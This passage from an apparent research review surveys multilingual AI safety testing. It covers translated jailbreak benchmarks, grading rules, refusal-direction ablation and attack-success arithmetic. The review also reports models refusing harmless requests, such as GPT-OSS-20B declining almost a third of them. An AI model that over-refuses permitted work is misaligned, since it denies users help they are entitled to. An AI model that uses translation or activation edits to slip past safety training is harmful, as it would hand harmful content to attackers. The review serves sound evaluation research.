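The effect of language on safety varied by model. Olmo refused every unsafe request in English but complied with nearly one in seven translated ones, so testing it only in English would have missed these failures. Llama-3.3-70B was least safe in English. Qwen3.5-27B did well in every language and refused few harmless requests, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was similarly safe but refused almost a third of them. The refusal rates for harmless requests may be too high, because the safety experts who checked a sample agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of cases.

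The direction of the gap can depend on the requests. Gemma complied more often in English than in translation on HarmBench, but on a second set of 500 requests its compliance rate was 0.8% in English and 3.2% in translation. The comparison is also imperfect because the translated requests differ from the English originals in wording as well as language. To keep the translation model from refusing harmful text, Neuwinger and colleagues removed the harmful terms, translated the remaining template and filled the gaps with new terms in the target language. They also paraphrased the templates. They put English through the same steps, and those versions would be a fairer baseline than the unaltered originals in the table.

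### The Swahili result for Qwen-3-8B

The most extreme gap appears in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a safety training method. Before applying it, Qin and colleagues ran MultiJail on several models, including Alibaba's open model Qwen-3-8B. The results for Qwen-3-8B follow, with languages classed as in the original MultiJail study.

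| Language | Resource class | Failures out of 315 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 43 | 13.65% |
| Chinese | high | 20 | 6.35% |
| Italian | high | 44 | 13.97% |
| Vietnamese | high | 33 | 10.48% |
| Arabic | medium | 40 | 12.70% |
| Korean | medium | 42 | 13.33% |
| Thai | medium | 30 | 9.52% |
| Bengali | low | 70 | 22.22% |
| Javanese | low | 62 | 19.68% |
| Swahili | low | 299 | 94.92% |

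Without Swahili, the differences are modest. The other nine languages average 13.5%, almost exactly the English rate. Italian does slightly worse than English, and Thai does better than both. The rates for Bengali and Javanese are about twice those of most of the others, which fits the 2023 pattern. The low-resource average is 45.6% with Swahili and 21.0% without it, so the average that includes Swahili greatly overstates the problem in Bengali and Javanese.

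Resource level cannot explain the 75-point difference between Swahili and Javanese, since both are in the lowest class. Ifebi and colleagues even put Swahili in a higher-resource tier than Javanese. The Swahili translations are not an obvious cause either, because in 2023 ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to at most 16.5% of them.

Grading explains much more of the difference between the two studies' results. Both sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, where an invalid answer is irrelevant or does not form a natural sentence. Deng and colleagues, in the earlier study, counted only unsafe answers as successful attacks. Qin and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to classify the answers, counted invalid ones as well. If a model wrote nonsense in Swahili, its measured attack success rate would therefore be much higher in the later study.

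Qin and colleagues attribute most of the high Swahili rate to invalid answers. They give the breakdown for versions of the model they retrained. In one, the Swahili rate was still 63.81%, made up of 57.14% invalid and 6.67% unsafe answers. The Javanese rate in that version was 17.46%, and the researchers report that almost none of those failures were invalid answers, so Swahili would be safer than Javanese if only unsafe answers counted. The retrained model typically reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a proper answer in Swahili.

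That breakdown does not apply directly to the original rate of 94.92%. If retraining left the number of invalid answers unchanged, unsafe answers made up about 38 percentage points of the original rate. If retraining also made the model's Swahili more coherent, the unsafe share was smaller. Incoherence therefore best explains most of the unusually high Swahili rate, but the original model may still have been much less safe in Swahili than in English.

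Swahili would probably still be an outlier with a different judge. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 grade the same answers to a second set of 500 requests. With GPT-4o as judge, the Swahili rate was 97.2% and the average over ten languages was 22.1%. With GPT-5.5, the average fell to 17.2%. Even if the whole difference came from Swahili, its rate would still be about 48%, more than twice that of any other language. However, all three judges counted invalid answers as failures, so their agreement does not show whether that rule is sensible.

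Other models also did badly in Swahili, but apparently for a different reason. Meta's Llama-3-8B had a rate of 69.5% in Swahili and 39.4% in Javanese, and Qin and colleagues say that invalid answers were negligible outside the Qwen models. If that is right, similar Swahili results reflect trouble writing the language in one model and a safety failure in another. The older Llama-2-7B had a lower rate in Swahili (32.1%) than in Thai (51.4%), so the order of languages from safe to unsafe varies between models.

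### Counting answers that are neither harmful nor refusals

Yong and colleagues published the share of unclear answers for each language, so the same results can be graded under different rules. The first rule in the table counts harmful answers as a share of all answers. The second excludes unclear answers, and the third counts them as successful attacks.

| Language | Harmful only | Unclear answers left out | Harmful plus unclear |
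|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 46.6% | 81.7% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 14.1% | 19.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers in Hmong is 29% or 95%, depending on the rule for counting unclear answers. Zulu has the highest rate under the first rule, and Hmong does under the other two. The English rate is the same under all three because GPT-4 gave no unclear answers in English. The choice of rule therefore affects both the order of the languages and the size of the gap between them.

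Each rule suits a different purpose. For judging the risk from attackers, only harmful answers should count, since nonsense is of no use to an attacker. But a low rate by this rule can reflect the model's poor command of the language, and could rise as the model improves. Leaving out unclear answers gives a better idea of how often the model refuses requests it understands. Counting them as failures measures how often the model responds properly, which matters to users but has little to do with danger. Deng and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 2-chat, which had the lowest unsafe rate of the three open models they tested but gave far more invalid answers.

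*Minionese* counts any coherent answer as a successful attack unless WildGuard, a safety classifier, labels it a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues remove answers that are very short, contain garbled characters or are in neither the expected language nor English. Nearly all answers passed this filter, and the researchers conclude that the high success rates reflect genuine safety failures. However, the filter does not check whether answers are relevant. In Yong and colleagues' test, some of GPT-4's unclear answers only translated the request into English. Such an answer could pass the filter and count as a successful attack.

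*Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that, in another test, Qwen 3 32B mostly refused fewer than 20% of harmful requests across six languages but gave harmful answers at only a moderate rate, so many of its answers must have been neither refusals nor harmful. The 100% rate for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba therefore shows that the model never clearly refused, but it may have given useful help much less often.

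### Errors in translation

A mistranslated request can lose its harmful meaning, in which case a model that answers it has done nothing wrong. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes mistook a request for a computer script for one about a theatre play. A clumsy translation can also keep a harmful intention but hide it from a model that would have recognised it in normal phrasing.

Deng and colleagues found that replacing MultiJail's human translations with machine translations raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate only slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. Repeated translation had a much larger effect in *Minionese*, where Ifebi and colleagues translated requests into another language, back into English, and then into the other language again. Attack success rose from 14% to 51% for Aya-Expanse-8B in Korean and from 15% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that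 the altered phrasing makes it harder for the models to detect harm. Some requests may also have become vague or harmless in translation, and a test that counts every non-refusal as a success cannot distinguish these from harmful requests that the model failed to detect.

Marx and Dunaiski guarded against bad translations by translating each request back into English and keeping only those that matched the original especially well on three measures. This filter made the test much smaller and probably favoured short and simple requests, which may not be typical of what people ask.

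Testers often translate the answers into English too, so that they or a judge model can grade them. Translation can make an incoherent answer look better than it is, because systems can turn badly damaged text into fluent English, as Peters and Martins found with misspelled French. It can also make the wording of a refusal less clear. Deng and colleagues report strong agreement between GPT-4 and human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both read the same English translations. The agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 graded the translations well, but not that the translations matched the original answers.

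The check by Qin and colleagues has the same limit. Five people graded a sample of answers and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time, but they read the answers in Google's English translation, so the check did not validate the grades in the original languages, as the researchers acknowledge. The three judge models all agreed on 85% of the 280,000 answers on which they were compared. Two judges weak in Javanese might make the same mistake, so a check by native speakers would be more convincing than a third model.

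### Harms that a translated list leaves out

Even a perfect translation of an English list of unsafe requests reflects the concerns of the people who wrote the list. It may mention an extremist group that speakers of the new language have never heard of and leave out the ones they know. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that translated English benchmarks represent local harms poorly. They also find fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions.

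Neuwinger and colleagues tried to fill this gap with localised requests. One language model described each culture's groups, events and institutions, and another checked which of them fitted a given request. Safety experts who spoke the languages rated a sample of the finished prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit.

The researchers report that localised requests exposed failures that translated ones had missed, although models complied with localised requests less often on average. Across eight models and two sets of requests, the compliance rate was lower for localised requests in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both findings can be true, because a model may comply with one version of a request and not the other. The averages also cover different requests, since the researchers kept a localised version only where a local term fitted naturally. The lower averages therefore do not show that local harms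 are a smaller problem.

Tests that use a list of harmful requests can also miss dangerous answers to ordinary questions. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The same model had learned to refuse requests that look harmful, and it complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in every version of Neuwinger and colleagues' test.

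### How better comprehension can lead to more harmful answers

To help with a harmful request, a model has to understand it, decide not to refuse, and write a usable answer. Suppose that a model understands a share *u* of the requests in some language and refuses a share *r* of those it understands. If it can write well enough to answer the rest, the share of harmful answers is

*h* = *u*(1 − *r*).

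In an invented example with 100 harmful requests, an early model understands 20 and refuses 5 of those, so it gives 15 harmful answers. Its successor understands 80 and refuses 40. It refuses 50% of the requests it understands, up from 25%, but it gives 40 harmful answers. A third model understands 95 and refuses 90, which leaves 5 harmful answers. The number of harmful answers first rises and then falls, although both comprehension and refusals improve at every step. The rise occurs when comprehension improves faster than safety training.

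In one experiment, Deng and colleagues paired an English jailbreak instruction with requests in other languages. When they translated the instruction too, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They suggest that the model was accidentally protected because it no longer fully understood the instruction. The smaller models in the injection tests may have resisted planted instructions partly for the same reason.

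Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, report a similar pattern in Indian languages. They rewrote 300 harmful questions with six persuasive techniques and translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, producing 7,200 prompts. They tested five open models and counted an attack as successful if Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer one of the two highest harm ratings. Attacks on Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English, succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi, but only 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that a low success rate may reflect short or incoherent answers instead of better safety.

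The other four models show no such simple order. The highest rate was in Bengali for Gemma3-4B (81.7%) and Sarvam-M (74.6%), in Marathi for Qwen3-8B (78.9%) and in Hindi for Llama-3.1-8B (71.6%). Comprehension seems to matter most when a model is much better at some of the languages than others, as Nanda is.

Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor in whether a jailbreak succeeds in a low-resource language. In their replayed conversations, success correlated with translation quality at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the measure, and Xhosa and Zulu had lower success rates and more nonsensical answers. Correlations this high were probably calculated from averages for whole languages, which would mean they rest on very few data points.

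Native speakers also corrected the first message of each conversation and carried on from there. The harmful rate rose from 45.7% to 58.0% in Xhosa and from 49.1% to 61.7% in Zulu. Unlike the automatic replay, the speakers could adapt their later messages to the model's answers. In English, where there was nothing to translate, people raised the rate even more, from 72.7% to 88.1%. Much of the gain in the African languages may therefore have come from adaptation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better translations.

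A model that understands a language better need not be less safe in it if its safety training covers that language. In the 2023 tests, SeaLLM-v2, a small open model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe responses in those languages less often than ChatGPT and GPT-4. Deng and colleagues attribute this to its language-specific safety training.

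## Studies of why safety training transfers unevenly between languages

Developers cannot write safety examples for thousands of languages, so they rely on refusals learned mainly in English to carry over to the rest. When refusals do not carry over, the model may have failed to understand the request, understood it but not represented it as harmful, or represented it as harmful but answered anyway.

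When a model gives a coherent and useful answer to a harmful request, it has understood the request, but it may have failed either to recognise the harm or to refuse. Researchers distinguish these failures by looking for a harm signal inside the model. If its internal representations of harmful and harmless Swahili requests are the same, the model has not recognised the harm. If they differ and the model still complies, the failure is more likely to be in refusal. The distinction matters for training because a model that already recognises harm in Swahili may need no Swahili safety examples.

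### Comparing activations between languages

Each layer of a language model turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers give the model the same request in English and Swahili and compare the activations at the same layer and position.

Comparing the raw points would be misleading, since all Swahili text may lie far from all English text. Researchers therefore average the activations for many harmful requests in one language and subtract the average for harmless requests in the same language:

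*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They then compare two languages' *r* vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This difference, *r*, is called the refusal direction because it can control refusals. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed for English prompts that removing the part of each activation that lies along *r* makes a model comply with harmful requests, and that adding *r* can make it refuse harmless ones.

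Models refuse most harmful English requests, so *r* could reflect the harm, the decision to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two in three open models by examining harmful requests that the models answered. At the end of the user's request, the models' internal representations of these requests resembled those of harmful requests they refused. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those of harmless requests.

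In a second experiment, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, to which it would normally answer no. Pushing the activations along the harm direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. This is causal evidence that a model can represent harm without refusing, at least in English, the language of the test requests.

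### A refusal direction shared across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and extracted refusal directions from several open models. Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in every language that had been safe. Removing directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the safe languages. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

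Refusal can work the same way in every language even though some languages are much less safe, because cosine similarity measures only the direction of a difference, not its size. In an invented example, a model refuses any request scoring above 5 along the refusal direction, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Language | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
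|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 10 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Second language | 0 | 4 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| Second language, 3 added to every score | 3 | 7 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The two languages share exactly the same direction, but harmful requests in the second language usually score below the refusal threshold. Raising every score restores most of the refusals but also causes the model to refuse about one in six harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding the direction only on harmful requests, so their low compliance rates do not show whether the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The technique may also be unreliable. When Qin and colleagues tested a remedy based on this work, Llama-3-8B's average failure rate rose from 21.2% to 22.4%.

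Wang and colleagues attribute the unsafe answers to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama-3.1-8B the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so separation by this measure cannot explain the difference between those two languages. In terms of the example above, the Yoruba groups may be distinct but both lie below the threshold, in which case the model would fail to refuse harmful requests even though it separates them from harmless ones.

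### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more such languages. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

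Removing the English direction raised compliance to at least 97.7% in all four. Because there was little room for a rise in Bashkir and Tajik, Ivanova divided each rise by the room available:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, which cut the few remaining refusals by 81% (Δ = 0.81). Removing the Belarusian direction also worked well in most cases. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English and lowered it to 72.2% in Bashkir itself.

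Ivanova concludes that directions from the two least safe languages do not reliably affect refusals in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. The weakness of these directions may also be partly an artefact, since researchers have few refusals from which to extract a direction when a model almost never refuses in a language.

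At the layer used for the test, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (a cosine of −0.01), yet the few refusals in Bashkir depended on the English direction. Adding the English direction also cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model apparently has a mechanism for refusing in these languages, but harmful requests seldom activate it. The study covered only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations through related languages, without native speakers.

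### Literal and localised requests in African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each that fitted local culture and usage. The researchers calculated *r* for each version and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

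retained share = (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>other</sub>) / (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>).

The share retained was below 10%, and often slightly negative, in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model in the main results. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27% for both versions. Most of the loss comes from the angle between the directions. The other languages' differences were roughly 30% to 60% as long as the English one, so they would have retained about that much if they had pointed the same way.

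The literal and localised versions, by contrast, had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 with each other. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the concepts but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms, which would be a failure to refuse. But the high similarity is weak evidence that the models recognise harm, because the two versions of a question share much of their content and the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both. Any other difference between the harmful and harmless sets, such as topic or phrasing, would also make the results similar.

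Mistral complied with one harmful request in an answer written in coherent, grammatical Swahili. This is better evidence of comprehension because the model must have understood the request, though it may not have recognised the harm.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend experiments that alter the activations. They also warn that tokenisers break Amharic into many fragments, which may distort the measurements. Their measure does not predict refusals well across languages. Hausa had one of the weakest links to the English direction, but the models' average probability of starting a standard refusal was 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages.

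These results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Removing a direction tests whether existing refusals depend on it, while the retained share measures how strongly an average harmful request activates it. Refusals can depend on the direction even when the retained share is close to zero, as they do in Bashkir. Oppong and colleagues also compared every language at one fixed layer, whereas Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal best matched the English one several layers after the standard layer, and the Tajik signal before it.

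### Harm that a probe can detect

Ifebi and colleagues looked for the harm signal with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the model's activations. They matched each harmful request in *Minionese* with a harmless one of similar length and structure. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

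The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from early layers onward in all but the lowest-resource languages. It was this high even in the group with Hindi and Swahili, where the models often complied with harmful requests. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the activations represent harm, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' performance fell almost to chance in the late layers, so the signal itself seems to fade.

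A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. The matched requests differ in their harmful phrases, so a probe could succeed by learning which words appear in them. The low scores for Yoruba and Zulu are not conclusive either. Ifebi and colleagues took activations after the markers that close the user's turn, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found mainly information about refusal. Harm might have been easier to detect slightly earlier.

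### Training a model to use the harm signal

Training offers a stronger test, because it changes the model and shows whether refusals return. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, trained open models on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean only, then tested them in ten languages. The method has three steps:

1. Find the layer where translations of the same request lie closest together compared with different requests in the same language. In Llama-3.1-8B this is layer 14 of 32.
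2. Freeze the model and train a small classifier to label requests as harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer.
3. Train the model to answer with the classifier's verdict in view. If the classifier detects harm, the model receives a written warning before it replies.

The table shows the share of MultiJail requests that received unsafe answers. Ordinary preference training (KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad) covered the same three languages, which did not include Swahili or Bengali.

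| Model | Language | Before | Preference training | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bengali | 39% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of ten | 21.0% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 56% | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bengali | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of ten | 12.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% |

The most revealing result is Qwen's in Swahili, where preference training had no effect, but a classifier that had seen no Swahili safety data gave the model enough information to refuse most of the requests. The model was frozen while the classifier was trained, so it already contained that information. The benefit also depended on which layer the classifier read. With the classifier on Llama's last layer, the average unsafe rate over two tests was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% from preference training.

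This is good evidence against a failure of comprehension, but it does not fully settle whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. The classifier may have detected a harm signal that was present in the model but did not affect its response. Or it may have detected only the meaning of the request and labelled it harmful using what it had learned from English.

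A model's comprehension of a language still limits how well the classifier detects harm in that language. Across Qwen2.5 models, the classifier detected harm in Swahili more accurately when the model scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, though the gains were smaller at higher scores. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to this relation with an R² of 0.988, but a curve with three adjustable parameters will fit a handful of models closely anyway.

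Average scores on three general-ability benchmarks rose slightly for both models, in English and in other languages, but Qwen's multilingual gain came entirely from one benchmark, and its scores on the other two fell slightly. The safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the models refuse harmless ones. The Swahili rates are the least certain, because GPT-4o, which graded the answers, was right on 80% of the Swahili answers that people checked, compared with 96.5% overall.

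### Teaching a model from its own English behaviour

The self-distillation method of Qin and colleagues adds no classifier and needs no model answers written in advance. It uses one model in two roles, a student and a frozen teacher:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
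3. One of the two writes an answer. In the version reported below, it is the student.
4. At each word or word fragment, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. It gives most weight to points where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which tend to be the words that express a refusal.

The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so Swahili and Javanese were again left out. The failure rates on MultiJail include invalid answers.

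| Model | Language | Before | Preference training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Swahili | 69.5% | 43.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Javanese | 39.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Average of ten | 21.2% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Swahili | 94.9% | 95.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Javanese | 19.7% | 21.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Average of ten | 21.7% | 18.7% | 10.0% |

The teacher has no safety knowledge that the student lacks, so the original model already had what it needed to refuse. For a language used in training, the English version could have made up for poor comprehension. That cannot explain Llama's improvement in Swahili, because training included no Swahili. Qwen-3-8B improved much less in Swahili, mainly because it gave invalid answers, a problem separate from all three explanations.

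Llama's general ability did not decline. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%, and its score on multilingual maths problems rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. Preserving general ability required both the English request and the instruction to reason. Giving the teacher only the English request still reduced the average failure rate to 7.0%, but the knowledge score dropped to 30.3% and the maths score to 16.0%. Giving the teacher ready-made refusals lowered the knowledge score even further, to 18.6%.

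The stable scores on knowledge and maths questions make it unlikely that the trained model refuses everything in unfamiliar languages. But such questions rarely look dangerous, so the scores would not show whether the model now refuses harmless questions about topics such as medicines or weapons. If it does, part of the improvement in Swahili may come from general caution instead of better use of a harm signal.

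### Which explanation fits best

For languages that a model knows moderately well, the results favour the explanation that the model fails to use information it already has. Safety training without any Swahili removed more than three-quarters of the unsafe Swahili answers in three of the four models above, which would hardly be possible if the models had not understood the requests. The probes and the shared refusal direction give less firm evidence that the models also recognise the harm, but that the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

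In the lowest-resource languages, it remains more plausible that the model fails to understand a request or to recognize it as harmful. The probes did worst in these languages, and neither remedy was tested on Yoruba, Zulu or Guarani. If the harm signal is missing in these languages, connecting it to refusal will not help, and the model would first need to learn more of the language.

Repeating the experiment of Zhao, Huang and colleagues in Swahili and Yoruba could settle much of what remains unclear. After a model complies with a harmful request, researchers could ask it, in the same language, whether the request might cause harm. If the answer is yes, the failure is in refusal. If the answer is no but the model can accurately explain what the request means, the failure is in recognizing harm.

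## Jailbreak benchmarks, red-team exercises and developers' reports

Most of the multilingual tests use plainly worded harmful requests. A determined attacker who is refused will rephrase the request, invent an innocent reason for it or approach it gradually over a conversation. Researchers study this persistence with fixed tests, which send the same prompts to every model, and with red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and adapt to the model's answers.

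Benchmarks test every model against the same list of attacks, which allows fair comparisons but leaves other attacks untested. Red teaming comes closer to measuring the worst case, but its results depend on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the model. Developers run both kinds of test before they release a model. They can test it without its external filters, which outsiders usually can't do, but they also decide which results to publish.

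### Requests and grading in HarmBench

The requests that Neuwinger and colleagues translated into many languages come from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The full list has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve an image. Another 100 come with background material that the answer has to use, which makes the model's help harder to replace with a web search. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching the web for answers to 20 requests from each of several lists, and could meet half of those from AdvBench but none of those with background material.

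HarmBench provides a fixed set of behaviours, and the attack method being tested turns each one into one or more prompts, or test cases, which it may tailor to the model. The attack success rate is the share of test cases that elicit the behaviour. A test case succeeds if the model does what was asked or clearly tries to, even if, for example, the code it writes doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its competence, and fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to apply it.

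They also fixed the maximum length of the answers. Earlier studies had often graded answers by looking for stock refusal phrases, and with that method, changing the maximum length could change the success rate by up to 30%. Rates from different papers were therefore hardly comparable.

The first experiments covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every model did poorly against at least one method, so resisting one attack is a poor guide to a model's robustness. Every method also had a low success rate against at least one model.

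### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

Many jailbreak papers report success rates near 100%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that these rates are often greatly exaggerated because graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Its benchmark has 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit. Each request is specific enough that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so a grader can tell whether the model has helped.

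A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model agrees to help but writes a vague answer that the judge rates 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing. These become 0.25 and 0.5, so the answer scores 0.375. A grader that only looks for refusals would give it 1.

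To compare grading methods, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers obtained from four models with 17 jailbreak methods. One of the models had been retrained to remove its safety training. In the table, the error is the average amount by which a grading method scored answers above the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely its ranking of the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse.

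| Grading method | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.354 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT judge | +0.012 | 0.85 |

Scoring responses by searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank less harmful jailbreaks higher, so it could mislead even a researcher who only wanted to know which attacks were most harmful. HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well as the StrongREJECT judge, although it accepts incorrect answers. Much of the agreement is probably because the classifier rejects incoherent answers, which are not clear attempts.

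Souly and colleagues explain the exaggeration by showing that jailbreaks can make a model less competent. They applied 37 jailbreak methods to harmful requests for the model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. The methods that most often got past other models' refusals tended to produce the worst answers. The same methods also lowered GPT-4o's score the most when applied to harmless multiple-choice questions.

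Ifebi and colleagues used the same kind of grading for their multilingual results as the two worst methods here, but grading by hand also leaves some doubt. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce Yong and colleagues' 43% rate for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent.

### The gap between ordinary and jailbreak conditions

Some models answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak success rate doesn't measure how much the jailbreak contributed. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, therefore tests systems with and without jailbreaks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ordinary safety test. For the jailbreak version, MLCommons adds publicly known attacks and grades the answers by the same rubric. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the two results, measured as an absolute decline.

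None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested performed as safely under attack as in ordinary conditions, so their ordinary safety scores overstated their resistance to attack. The gap probably understates what a skilled attacker could do, because developers can train their models to resist well-known attacks.

In its text results, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives no system the top safety grade, "Excellent", and gives only three systems the next grade, "Very Good". The grades are relative. "Very Good" means somewhat better than a reference system, so a customer would also need to know how safe the reference system is. The results don't name the systems, so they are useful as evidence about the field but not for choosing a product.

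According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the jailbreak test is also only in English, while the ordinary test covers English, French and Chinese. The jailbreak test so far cannot show whether jailbreaks widen the differences between languages or narrow them, as the English jailbreak instruction did for ChatGPT in 2023.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

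1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model resists 99% of attempted attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

Real attempts are not independent, and measured rates usually rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, and the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks.

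| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If half the requests in a test can never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, the average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 43% of the requests instead of 63%. Further attempts help only with the easier half. Repeating the same prompt adds nothing if the model always generates its most probable answer, as models do in HarmBench.

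An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Trying several kinds of attack also helps. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, no single method averaged more than about 0.74 against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 70B, but taking any method's best answer to each request raised the averages to between 0.95 and 0.99.

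Grading errors probably inflate those last figures. The judge gave harmless answers an average score of 0.039. In the extreme case where every error gave full marks, 37 harmless answers would include at least one false success 77% of the time. Most errors were presumably smaller, but a test that allows many attempts needs a more accurate judge than a test that allows one.

### Attackers that adapt to the model

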